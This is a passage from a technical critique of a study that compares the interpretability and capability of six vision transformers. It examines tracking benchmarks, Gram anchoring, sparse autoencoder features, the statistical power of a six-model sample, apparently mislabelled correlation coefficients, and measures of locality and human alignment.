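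The benchmark may also measure a different part of the network from the human study. Li and colleagues report results for each model's best layer, which is about 40% of the way through the supervised model and 65% of the way through CLIP, while the features in the human study come from the output end.

High accuracy on pairs of patches doesn't mean that a model represents whole objects. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that two patches of the same object are less likely to be recognized as such the farther apart they are, in both DINO and CLIP models. The signal is also weaker on large objects, and it separates two objects of the same category less reliably than objects of different categories. Part of the grouping score therefore reflects how similar nearby patches are.

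### Carrying a mask through a video

Colin and colleagues name object tracking in their introduction as one of the uses of these foundation models, but they don't test it.

The usual way to score tracking with a frozen model is label propagation, which Siméoni and colleagues take from earlier work, *Space-Time Correspondence as a Contrastive Random Walk* (2020). The outlines in the first frame give every patch there a label. For each patch $i$ in the next frame, the algorithm computes its cosine similarity to the patches of the first frame and of a few recent frames. It looks only within a limited neighbourhood, keeps the $k$ most similar patches, and averages their labels $y_j$:

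$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(x_i, x_j)/\tau}\, y_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(x_i, x_j)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much more weight the most similar patches get. Suppose $k = 3$ and $\tau = 0.1$, and the best matches are two dog patches with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a background patch with 0.7. Their weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 0.14, so the prediction for the new patch is about 91% dog. The algorithm then treats this prediction as a label for later frames, so a mistake in one frame can spread to the rest of the video.

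Researchers tune $k$, $\tau$ and the size of the neighbourhood on training videos. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same method to follow points on the human body, such as joints, and to carry labels for up to 20 body parts through long videos.

A good tracking score means that a patch on a cyclist's helmet still resembles the helmet a few frames later and doesn't resemble the road. This is close to what a person relies on when finding a known feature in a new image. But the algorithm compares whole vectors, so two helmet patches can match because they share dozens of features, none of which a person could describe.

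### Sparse autoencoders on video

*Prisma* (2025) is an open-source toolkit for studying the internals of image and video models. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) come closest to comparing interpretability with tracking performance. They trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, and on VideoMAE, which learns from video. They measured action recognition and the retrieval of videos from text, but not the tracking of outlines, and they did not have people judge the features in a controlled test.

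Dokme and Vishwanath's main finding is that the autoencoder's features flicker. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6. The correlation between a feature's activations in consecutive frames was 0.435 for DINOv2's raw units and 0.277 for the autoencoder's features. They attribute the flickering to the autoencoder keeping only the $k$ highest scores. A feature that ranks just within the top $k$ in one frame can fall out of it in the next, even if the scene has hardly changed.

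The autoencoders in the human study use the same rule and process each patch separately, so their features would probably flicker too. A feature that people can locate in photographs may therefore be hard to follow through a video, even if the underlying model tracks objects well.

Dokme and Vishwanath also computed an automatic monosemanticity score, which is high if the clips that activate a feature most are similar to each other. VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 about 0.36 when similarity was measured in each model's own representation, but both scored about 0.68 when it was measured in CLIP's. The large gap was therefore mostly due to measuring similarity differently for each model. On raw features, VideoMAE recognized actions better than DINOv2 (29.2% against 17.4%), though VideoMAE had been pretrained on the dataset used for this test. So the model that did better on this task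 did not have more monosemantic features when CLIP was used for both, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Within DINOv2, autoencoders with more monosemantic features tended to do worse at action recognition, with a Pearson correlation of about −0.88 across the seven versions in the main comparison. All seven use the same vision model and the differences between them are small, so this is evidence about how to build the autoencoder and doesn't show that better vision models are harder to interpret.

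### How Gram anchoring repairs patch features

Classification and segmentation performance can move in opposite directions within one model. While Siméoni and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3, its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but its segmentation score peaked at around 200,000 training steps and then fell below its early level.

At 200,000 training steps, the patches similar to a chosen patch were mostly close by or on the same object. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had become similar to it too, and the patch vectors had become more like the class token. The problem appeared in long training runs of models larger than ViT-Large, which has about 300 million parameters.

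Gram anchoring counters this by holding the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier version of the model. Let $X_S$ be a matrix whose rows are the current model's patch vectors for one image, scaled to length one, and let $X_G$ be the same for the earlier version. The product $X_S X_S^\top$, called the Gram matrix, lists the similarity of every patch to every other. The loss is the squared difference between the two matrices:

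$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2.$$

Suppose an image has only two patches, a bird and the sky, with a similarity of 0.1 in the earlier version and 0.6 now. Each matrix lists this pair twice, so the loss is $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Training reduces this loss by moving the similarity back toward 0.1. The vectors can change as long as their similarities stay the same. For example, rotating all of them by $Q$ leaves the loss unchanged because $(X_S Q)(X_S Q)^\top = X_S X_S^\top$.

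Siméoni and colleagues added the Gram anchoring loss only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. On ADE20K, the model scored 50.3 without Gram anchoring and 53.6 with it. The score rose to 55.7 when they ran the earlier version of the model on images at twice the resolution and shrank its output to match, which smooths out irregular patches. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%. The finished model scored 83.3 on DAVIS at the highest resolution they tested, compared with 76.6 for the largest DINOv2. Gram anchoring may account for only part of that lead, because the DINOv3 model is also about six times larger.

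However, the human study used the base-sized DINOv3, which Siméoni and colleagues trained without Gram anchoring. They distilled it from the large model, which Gram anchoring had repaired, and saw no degradation that called for the extra loss. Colin and colleagues credit the loss for DINOv3's high localizability. For that to be right, the benefit must have passed from the large model to the base-sized one during distillation. This is plausible, but DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in its training images, patch size and position embeddings, any of which could have contributed.

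The effect of Gram anchoring varies between models. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a version that used an original DINO model as its reference. It made ViT-B much better at matching patches between views, but had small and mixed effects on how well a probe could recover a patch's appearance. In ViT-L, the probe recovered appearance better in the deeper layers, but matching didn't consistently improve.

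### Tracking scores next to localizability

Siméoni and colleagues give tracking scores for base-sized versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, both of which are in the human study. They also tested SigLIP 2, but the human study used the original SigLIP. The table shows these scores beside localizability only as an illustration, because three models, one of them mismatched, aren't enough to test whether the two measures are related.

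| Model | DAVIS tracking | Localizability with RISE | Localizability with HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| DINOv2 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| SigLIP 2 (tracking), SigLIP (localizability) | 63.2 | 71.4 | 57.8 |

DINOv3 scores highest on every measure. With HSIC heatmaps, the three models rank in the same order on localizability as on tracking, but this would happen by chance one time in six. With RISE heatmaps, DINOv2 and SigLIP have nearly the same localizability, although their tracking scores are almost 10 points apart.

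CLIP could easily be an exception to the pattern, with high localizability but poor tracking. It matches DINOv3 on localizability, but it learns from captions, and models that do so tend to track poorly. Besides SigLIP 2, Siméoni and colleagues tested the base version of Perception Encoder, another such model, which scored only 44.5 on tracking.

Tracking scores also depend heavily on resolution. The largest DINOv2 scores 63.9 on DAVIS when the short side of the video is 420 pixels and 76.6 when it is 1,260. The scores in the table use videos with a short side of about 960 pixels, which gives DINOv3 a grid of 60 × 107 patches. The features in the participants' click task come from a 14 × 14 grid, so the tracking scores were measured with more than thirty times as many patches.

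Model size has a less consistent effect. DINOv2's small, base and large versions all score between 72.9 and 73.6, while DINOv3 rises from 72.7 to 79.9 over the same sizes. Training on video doesn't guarantee good tracking. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports that the video model V-JEPA 2 scores 52.5 on DAVIS at low resolution, compared with 63.9 for a DINOv2 of about the same size. V-JEPA 2's successor, V-JEPA 2.1, scores 68.1.

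A proper comparison would require no new training or participants. Researchers could run label propagation on the six models from the human study, at 224 pixels to accommodate the supervised ones, and compare the results with the existing localizability scores.

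## How much can a comparison of six models show?

Six models are too few to show that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The correlations Colin and colleagues report would be unsurprising if the true relationship were strongly negative, and most of them would be unsurprising if it were moderately positive. Their finding that supervised models have more interpretable features than foundation models is more secure for these six models, but the two groups differ in several ways, and the result may also depend on the sparse autoencoders.

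### Confidence intervals for six models

A correlation is "not significant" if a sample could easily produce it by chance when the true correlation is zero. Other true values could easily produce it too, and a confidence interval shows which ones. The usual method, Fisher's transformation, converts $r$ into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which varies from sample to sample in a roughly normal way, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. With six models this is 0.577, so a 95% interval extends $1.96 \times 0.577 \approx 1.13$ to either side. For ImageNet accuracy and localizability, $r = -0.48$ gives $z \approx -0.52$ and an interval from −1.65 to 0.61. Converting the ends back into correlations gives −0.93 to 0.54.

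| Benchmark | Measure of interpretability | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Localizability | −0.48 | −0.93 to 0.54 |
| ImageNet | Plausibility | −0.60 | −0.95 to 0.41 |
| ADE20K | Localizability | −0.54 | −0.94 to 0.48 |
| ADE20K | Plausibility | −0.77 | −0.97 to 0.11 |
| Grouping | Localizability | 0.12 | −0.77 to 0.85 |
| Grouping | Plausibility | 0.09 | −0.78 to 0.84 |

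The intervals for ImageNet and ADE20K exclude a strong positive correlation, which counts against the hope that the most capable model will usually be the most interpretable as well. These intervals don't exclude zero or a strong negative correlation. The intervals for grouping exclude very little.

The true uncertainty is probably larger. Fisher's method is rough for samples this small, and it assumes the models were drawn at random from a larger population, whereas Colin and colleagues chose well-known ones. The same formula gives an interval of −0.55 to −0.45 for the automated scores of 835 models, but that is too narrow as well because many of those models are closely related.

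### The chance of detecting a real correlation

With six models, the standard test of a correlation has the p-value

$$p = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}|r| + \tfrac{1}{2}|r|^3,$$

which is below 0.05 only if $|r|$ exceeds 0.81. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6. On Fisher's scale this is 0.69 and the threshold is 1.13, so a sample has to overshoot the true value by 0.44, or 0.76 standard errors. That happens about 22% of the time. (A small correction for bias raises this to about 25%.) So a study of six models would miss a correlation of 0.6 in three out of four attempts or more, and it would miss one of 0.8 about half the time.

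To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, researchers need about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z}\right)^2 + 3$$

models. A true correlation of 0.5 has $z = 0.55$ and requires about 29 models, and one of 0.3 requires about 85. The earlier forced-choice study by Zimmermann and colleagues also fell well short of this. With nine models, its chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 was about 40%.

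One might reply that six models were enough to find a significant correlation with locality, which is how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Locality correlates with localizability at 0.91. But this doesn't show that accuracy matters less than locality. Ignoring the signs, a rough test of whether 0.91 differs from 0.48 gives a p-value of about 0.2. (It treats the two correlations as independent, which they aren't quite.)

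### What it would take to show that there is no correlation

An equivalence test can support the claim that a correlation is negligible. Researchers decide what counts as negligible, for example anything between −0.3 and 0.3. They then run two one-sided tests, and must reject both the hypothesis that the correlation is −0.3 or lower and the hypothesis that it is 0.3 or higher. This is equivalent to checking that the correlation's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

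A comparison of six models could never pass the test. Even if the observed correlation were zero, the 90% interval would run from −0.74 to 0.74. Passing with an observed correlation of zero would take at least 32 models, and having an 80% chance of passing when the true correlation is zero would take about 93.

A study of 93 models might not need many more participants than the six-model study. Testing more models with fewer features each is worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile to test more features with fewer clicks each. The six-model study's 8,900 clicks would give 93 models about 96 clicks each. In the pilot, 80 clicks on 80 different features gave a model score with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The six models' localizability scores have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so 96 clicks per model would separate the models imperfectly but usefully. The main extra work would be training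 a sparse autoencoder for every model.

### Coefficients that six ranks can't produce

Colin and colleagues label their correlations with model properties as Spearman's. With six models and no ties, Spearman's formula reduces to $\rho = 1 - D/35$, where $D$ is the sum of the squared rank differences. $D$ is always even because the rank differences add up to zero. The coefficient can therefore take at most 36 values: 1, 0.943, 0.886, 0.829 and so on down to −1, in steps of 2/35.

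Their correlation between the order of the models under RISE and HSIC heatmaps fits this rule, since $D$ is 10 and they report 0.714. But of the 33 correlations they report between a measure of interpretability and some other property of the models, 23 match none of the possible values. Among them are the correlations of locality with localizability (0.91) and plausibility (0.99). Even if they cut off digits instead of rounding, 18 don't match. A tie between two models' locality scores could produce 0.99, but not 0.91.

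The p-values support the same conclusion. By the formula above, a rank correlation of 0.6 always gives $p = 0.208$. Colin and colleagues report $p = 0.209$ for one coefficient of 0.6 and $p = 0.205$ for another, so the unrounded coefficients must be about 0.599 and 0.603.

The most likely explanation is that most of these are Pearson coefficients with the wrong label. Recalculating them from each model's accuracy and locality would show whether this is right. The mistake would matter more for the positive findings than for the results on capability, which it would hardly affect. None of the capability results is significant with either coefficient, and Fisher's intervals were designed for Pearson's.

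### Thirty-three tests

The 33 correlations come from testing each of eleven model properties against localizability, plausibility and agreement. Seven have a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 1.7 expected by chance. None of these involves capability. Three involve locality, three involve coarse-grained alignment (agreement with people on which broad kinds of thing are similar), and one involves how well the heatmaps compress, which Colin and colleagues use as a second indicator of locality.

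The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/33 \approx 0.0015$. Only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility passes, with a p-value of about 0.00015, and the next smallest p-value is 0.011. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the share of false discoveries, also keeps only this correlation.

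Even that result depends on which correlation coefficient was used. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, so an exact two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below $2/720 \approx 0.0028$. If the coefficients really were Spearman's, no result from six models could remain significant under such a test after a Bonferroni correction. The correction is harsh here because the 33 tests overlap a lot, but the positive findings still need checking in a larger study.

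### Two supervised models against four foundation models

The differences between individual models are better established, because Colin and colleagues measured hundreds of features for each. But the p-values for those differences apply only to the models in the study. A claim about supervised and foundation models in general rests on two supervised models and four foundation models. If the type of training made no difference, the supervised models would still take the top two places by chance one time in 15.

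Anything that separates the two supervised models from the other four will also correlate with interpretability. One example is the quality of the autoencoders, which Colin and colleagues report as the share of variance in each model's representation that its autoencoder reproduces.

| Model | Variance reproduced | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 71.5% | 0.274 |
| ViT-B | 71.5% | 0.273 |
| CLIP | 72.6% | 0.266 |
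| DINOv2 | 80.2% | 0.259 |
| DINOv3 | 82.1% | 0.260 |
| SigLIP | 89.6% | 0.253 |

The better the autoencoder reconstructs a model, the lower the model's plausibility, with Pearson and Spearman correlations both about −0.94. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction can't explain the gap, because a poor autoencoder should make a model look less interpretable, and the correlation is the opposite. They add that ViT-S and ViT-B differ by 5.7 points on localizability despite nearly identical reconstruction, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 by about 9 points despite similar reconstruction. But the models in each pair differ by only 0.001 on plausibility. A poor reconstruction could also make a model look more interpretable, if the autoencoder captures the obvious features and misses the obscure ones. The correlation doesn't show that this happened, but six models are too few to rule it out.

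The choice of images is a more familiar problem. An ImageNet probe selected the features, and in a supervised model it will tend to pick those that training developed for classifying photographs. DINOv2 was never trained to classify photographs, so the probe picks whichever of its features happen to be useful for that task.

Colin and colleagues say only that their supervised models come from timm, which offers several versions of ViT-B/16, so it is unclear exactly what data the models were trained on. Some versions were trained only on the 1.28 million images in ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and others were first trained on about 14 million images in some 21,000 categories. If the study used a version trained on the larger set, its supervised baseline also had fairly broad pretraining, and it would differ from the foundation models more in the labels than in the breadth of the data.

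To separate these explanations, researchers could fine-tune DINOv2 on ImageNet labels and repeat the click task. If its features then became as easy to locate as ViT-B's, labelled training would explain much of the gap. Researchers could also use a segmentation probe on ADE20K photographs to select features from all six models, then check whether the supervised models still lead.

Testing one layer per model is reasonable for people who reuse the final output, but the models might rank differently at other layers. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* used a language model instead of people to score autoencoder features from several layers of DINO on bird photographs. The scores were 0.30 at layer 2, 0.40 at layer 5, 0.30 at layer 8 and 0.35 at the final layer. No human study has compared foundation models' autoencoder features layer by layer.

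Colin and colleagues list model size among their limitations. Five of the six models are base-sized, which keeps size from confounding the comparison but leaves open whether the gap persists or reverses in larger models. It may also make a correlation with capability harder to find, because models of one size tend to have similar scores. If a sample has only a fraction $u$ of the full spread in capability, a correlation of $r$ shrinks to

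$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

If the models varied half as much in capability, a correlation of 0.6 would fall to 0.35, and the number of models needed to detect it would rise from about 20 to about 62.

They also acknowledge that an outside model has to score the descriptions and may bring its own biases. They reply that every model gets the same scorer, so the biases stay constant, but the same scorer can still favour some models. CLIP learned from captions, which mostly name objects, so it may give higher scores to descriptions of object features, and supervised models may have more of these. The six alternative scorers don't settle this, since they all learned from images with text too. The click task avoids the problem, but the supervised models' lead on that task depends more on the choice of heatmap.

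Colin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that comparing six architectures limits statistical power and makes it difficult to separate properties that vary together. But they state without qualification in the abstract that interpretability does not correlate with performance.

### Are autoencoder features a fair unit of comparison?

Colin and colleagues test autoencoder features instead of single units so that superposition doesn't put some models at a disadvantage. This works only if the autoencoders recover each model's features about equally well.

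The study partly tested this with a second seed. A feature counted as stable if the second dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. By this lenient standard, 84% of DINOv2's features and 80% of ViT-B's were stable, but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. So about half of the CLIP features in the study might not have appeared with a different seed.

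Leaving out the unstable features changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points, and the supervised models still scored highest. But CLIP fell to 76.4 and SigLIP rose to 74.3, which reduced the gap between them from 8.3 points to 2.1. Colin and colleagues didn't test people on the second set of dictionaries, which would have been a stronger check.

A different type of autoencoder can completely change the ranking of the vision models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared three types on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer, using three image collections. The "vanilla" type encourages sparsity with a penalty on large activations. TopK is the type Colin and colleagues used. Matching pursuit picks the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts it, and repeats 100 times.

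The researchers divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model write a caption for every square. They gave the language model Gemma the captions and a feature's activations for five images, and it generated an explanation of what the feature seemed to respond to. Gemma then used this explanation and the captions of ten other images to predict the feature's activations in those images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The table shows averages over the three collections.

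| Autoencoder | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| TopK | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With vanilla autoencoders, SigLIP scores highest on all three collections and the supervised model scores lowest, but with matching pursuit, SigLIP scores lowest on all three. A researcher who used only one type of autoencoder could have confidently drawn the opposite conclusion about SigLIP from one who used the other.

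These scores are a weak guide to what people would understand. The captions leave out much of what is in the image, and the human check was small. Sixteen people explained and predicted two features, one for branches and one for water. Their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 across 14 images, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The low TopK scores may also be weak evidence about the autoencoders in the six-model study, because the TopK autoencoders here were hardly sparse. They kept 20% of their 12,288 features active, or about 2,460 features to rebuild a vector of at most 768 numbers.

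Other automatic measures don't solve this problem, because their results don't agree. Across the 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, neither Gemma's score nor the monosemanticity score correlated strongly with any other measure, including reconstruction quality.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared autoencoder features with labels that people had given to photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They counted a feature as present in an image if its activation was above zero, and measured how well this matched a label with the $F_1$ score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

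$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose 60 birds have striped bellies, and a feature is active for 40 birds, 30 of them striped. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5, and $F_1$ is 0.6. If a second feature is active for 20 of the remaining striped birds and no others, the two features together cover 50 of the 60 striped birds and 10 birds without stripes, and $F_1$ rises to 0.83. Klotz and colleagues found that groups of up to three features consistently matched labels better than single features. This complicates the human study, where people see one feature at a time. If an autoencoder splits a recognizable concept into several parts, each part may be hard to describe.

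A feature can also match a label without responding to the thing itself. One feature that matched "sports ball" was most active for tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird was changed, and in 2,534 pairs, one kind of object was removed from a scene. If a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the features for "striped" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. The score is the average change in the "striped" features minus the average change in the "solid" features. If the "striped" features switch on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 50%, with no changes the other way, the score is $0.6 - (-0.5) = 1.1$ out of a possible 2.

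When the measurements were repeated on untrained autoencoders and on random activations, scores on the edited images fell almost to zero, and the match with labels clearly dropped. The monosemanticity score barely changed, so it doesn't distinguish a useful dictionary from a meaningless one.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP, the score on edited birds peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. The decline was milder on DINOv2. Giving every vision model the same autoencoder settings, as Colin and colleagues did, may therefore be unfair to models that work better with a different dictionary size.

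The size of this effect in the human study is hard to guess. Klotz and colleagues trained their dictionaries on class tokens, and some of the large ones overfitted because the bird collection is small. Colin and colleagues trained on roughly 250 million patch vectors, which can support a much larger dictionary. Klotz and colleagues also compared a large CLIP with a small DINOv2, so model size could explain part of the difference.

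Running the click task on two more sets of features would answer much of this. Features from an untrained autoencoder would show how well people do when the dictionary has learned nothing. Features from a second type of autoencoder would show whether ViT-B still leads and SigLIP still trails. At the original study's rate, each set would take about 8,900 clicks.

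## What does go with interpretability, if capability does not?

Among the six vision transformers in the clicking and description study, models score higher on interpretability if their features are active in small parts of an image, and if they agree with people about which broad kinds of thing are similar. The evidence for locality is fairly good for so few models. The evidence for agreement with people is weaker, because another group's measurements of similar models suggest the opposite.

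### Measuring how local a feature is

A feature that is active in one small place gives people something definite to look for. Colin and colleagues measure this locality with the Hoyer score of the feature's heatmap. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, it is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, $\sqrt{n} = 2$, and the score works out as follows.

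| Heatmap | $\lVert x \rVert_1$ | $\lVert x \rVert_2$ | Ratio | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 2.65 | 1.89 | 0.11 |

A feature that is equally active on $m$ of a grid's $n$ squares and inactive on the rest scores $(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{m})/(\sqrt{n} - 1)$. On a 14 × 14 grid, a feature active on four squares scores 0.92, and one active on 49 squares, a quarter of the image, scores 0.54. Colin and colleagues average the score over the nine photographs that most activate a feature, and then over all of a model's features.

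The last heatmap in the table is the first one with 1 added to every pixel, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.11. RISE heatmaps can contain such a constant, because every pixel gets some value if the feature stays slightly active no matter which part of the image is covered. A low score can therefore come from a faint background rather than a wide active region.

The Hoyer score also ignores where the pixels are. The heatmaps (3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1) score the same, so a feature that is active on a few specks in opposite corners counts as local. To check for this, Colin and colleagues measured the compressed file size of each heatmap, since one patch of activation compresses better than scattered specks.

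| Property of the heatmaps | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer score | 0.91 (p = 0.011) | 0.99 (p < 0.001) | 0.82 (p = 0.048) |
| Compressed file size | −0.64 (p = 0.17) | −0.52 (p = 0.29) | −0.88 (p = 0.021) |

More interpretable models have heatmaps that compress to smaller files, as expected, but only the correlation with agreement is significant. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that compression is a weak check, because a heatmap with the same value everywhere also compresses very well.

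### Do the heatmaps create the link with locality?

The Hoyer scores and the localizability scores are both computed from RISE heatmaps. The Hoyer scores, which measure locality, use heatmaps of the nine photographs on the panel, while the localizability scores use heatmaps of the new photograph that people click on. But if RISE produces blurry, noisy maps for a particular model, its Hoyer score will be low, and clicks on its features will score badly even when people click in the right place.

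The uneven chance level of the click score can't be the cause, because it puts local features at a disadvantage.

Descriptions allow a better check, because Colin and colleagues score them without using heatmap values. Locality correlates even more closely with plausibility than with localizability. However, they still use the heatmaps to choose which part of each photograph the description has to fit. If a feature is active over a whole beach, the crop may show only sand, and the correct description "beach" will fit it poorly.

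Scoring against whole photographs avoids this problem. Colin and colleagues did this too, and across the six models the resulting scores correlate at 0.97 with those from crops. They don't correlate the whole-photograph scores with locality, but the possible range follows from the other figures. For any three quantities $a$, $b$ and $c$, Pearson's $r_{ac}$ must lie within

$$r_{ab}\,r_{bc} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{ab}^2)(1 - r_{bc}^2)}.$$

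If the published 0.99 is a Pearson coefficient, the correlation between locality and plausibility is above 0.9 when plausibility is measured from whole photographs rather than crops, so the cropping doesn't explain the link between the two.

When HSIC heatmaps replace RISE in scoring the clicks, localizability correlates with plausibility at about 0.72, so the same formula puts its correlation with locality between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. That is still positive, but clearly lower than 0.91 and probably not significant with six models. Some of the original correlation with localizability seems to come from using RISE for both measures.

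This objection applies least to agreement, which only compares people's descriptions with each other. Even so, poor heatmaps on the panel could have misled participants. A measure of locality that doesn't use RISE would help, such as the Hoyer score of the sparse autoencoder's activations on the grid of patches. Colin and colleagues could compute it without new participants.

It is also unclear what makes a model's features local. Colin and colleagues point to DINOv3's Gram anchoring loss. But locality and plausibility have a correlation of 0.99, so the models' order should be nearly the same on both. CLIP is far enough ahead of DINOv3 on plausibility that its features must be at least as local, and the two supervised models' features must be more local still. Neither CLIP nor the supervised models had such a loss. Perhaps learning to name objects makes features local. If so, locality may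 only be a sign of supervised training in this comparison.

### Concentrated units in the nine-model study

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link in 2023 and didn't find one. They reasoned that people might predict a unit more easily if its activation was concentrated in one place. For each unit they had tested in the convolutional networks, they compared the local contrast of its activation map with its score on the forced-choice test. Spearman's correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, depending on the network. Neither the share of locations where a unit is inactive nor the share of images in which it is inactive everywhere was strongly related to the scores.

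Noise in the scores can't explain this. It limits the observable correlation to about 0.82, so a true correlation of 0.9 would still appear as about 0.74 (0.9 × 0.82).

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. The forced-choice test doesn't require participants to know where a unit is active. Someone who has seen nine photographs of birds can choose the parrot over the lorry without knowing whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak or the branch. A high score in the click task depends on that knowledge.

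Superposition could also hide a link between locality and interpretability in individual units. A unit might be active on only one small spot in every photograph, but people would still find it hard to predict if that spot were a dog's snout in some and a car's wheel in others. Sparse autoencoder features should have less of this problem.

Sparseness across images is different from locality. A unit for stormy skies is inactive in nearly all photographs, which makes it very sparse, but when it is active, its activation covers the top half of the image.

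Finally, two scores can be correlated across model averages without being correlated across the features within each model. Suppose model A's features average 0.6 on the Hoyer score and 85 on the click score, and model B's average 0.4 and 70. Model A is higher on both, but within each model, local features may be no easier to locate than diffuse ones. This would happen if something about the whole model, such as training with labels, raised both averages.

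Colin and colleagues have the data to test this, because every feature they tested has its own heatmaps and clicks. If ViT-B's local features were no easier to locate than its diffuse ones, a training loss that makes features more local would probably not make them easier to understand.

### Which of three images is the odd one out?

To compare how similar images are in a model with how similar people find them, researchers show people three images and ask which one differs most from the other two. They then compute the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for each pair of images, and count the image outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. The score is the share of triplets for which the model's choice matches people's, and guessing would score one third.

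*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff et al., 2024) found that a supervised ViT-B represents lizards much like some plants and fruits, which can share their texture, colour or background. Suppose a model has only two features, "animal" and "green", and represents a lizard as $(1, 3)$, a leaf as $(0, 3)$ and a cat as $(1, 0)$. The cosine similarity is 0.95 between lizard and leaf, 0.32 between lizard and cat, and 0 between leaf and cat. This makes the cat the odd one out, though most people would probably choose the leaf.

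THINGS, the largest of the datasets that Colin and colleagues used, covers 1,854 kinds of object. It contains 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people about triplets of different objects, so most of the comparisons are coarse-grained. Some triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, have no obvious answer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives the highest achievable score as about 67%.

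Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected Levels to separate broad from fine distinctions. They showed ImageNet photographs to 473 people in three kinds of triplet:

- Coarse-grained triplets show three different categories. One person's choice matched the majority of the others 62% of the time.
- Fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, with 66% agreement.
- Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another, with 89% agreement.

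NIGHTS, from the developers of DreamSim, tests finer visual similarity. Colin and colleagues also measured how much the image regions that drive a model's decisions overlap with those people attend to.

| Agreement with people on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, coarse-grained | 0.84 (p = 0.036) | 0.85 (p = 0.030) | 0.85 (p = 0.03) |
| Levels, coarse-grained | 0.71 (p = 0.11) | 0.60 (p = 0.21) | 0.60 (p = 0.21) |
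| Levels, class-boundary | 0.58 (p = 0.22) | 0.72 (p = 0.11) | 0.42 (p = 0.40) |
| Levels, fine-grained | 0.20 (p = 0.71) | 0.26 (p = 0.62) | −0.06 (p = 0.92) |
| NIGHTS, fine-grained | −0.41 (p = 0.42) | −0.47 (p = 0.35) | −0.33 (p = 0.52) |
| Where to look | 0.14 (p = 0.80) | 0.21 (p = 0.70) | 0.30 (p = 0.56) |

Colin and colleagues conclude that features are easier to understand when a model groups things into the same broad categories as people do. This is plausible, since a feature that is active for both lizards and leaves would produce a confusing panel of photographs. Colin and colleagues also note that the models hardly differ on fine-grained similarity, and all six do score between 83.5% and 87.8% on NIGHTS. But the pretrained models that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested varied more on the fine-grained triplets in Levels, scoring between 41% and 63%, so a lack of variation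 is less likely to explain the weak correlations there.

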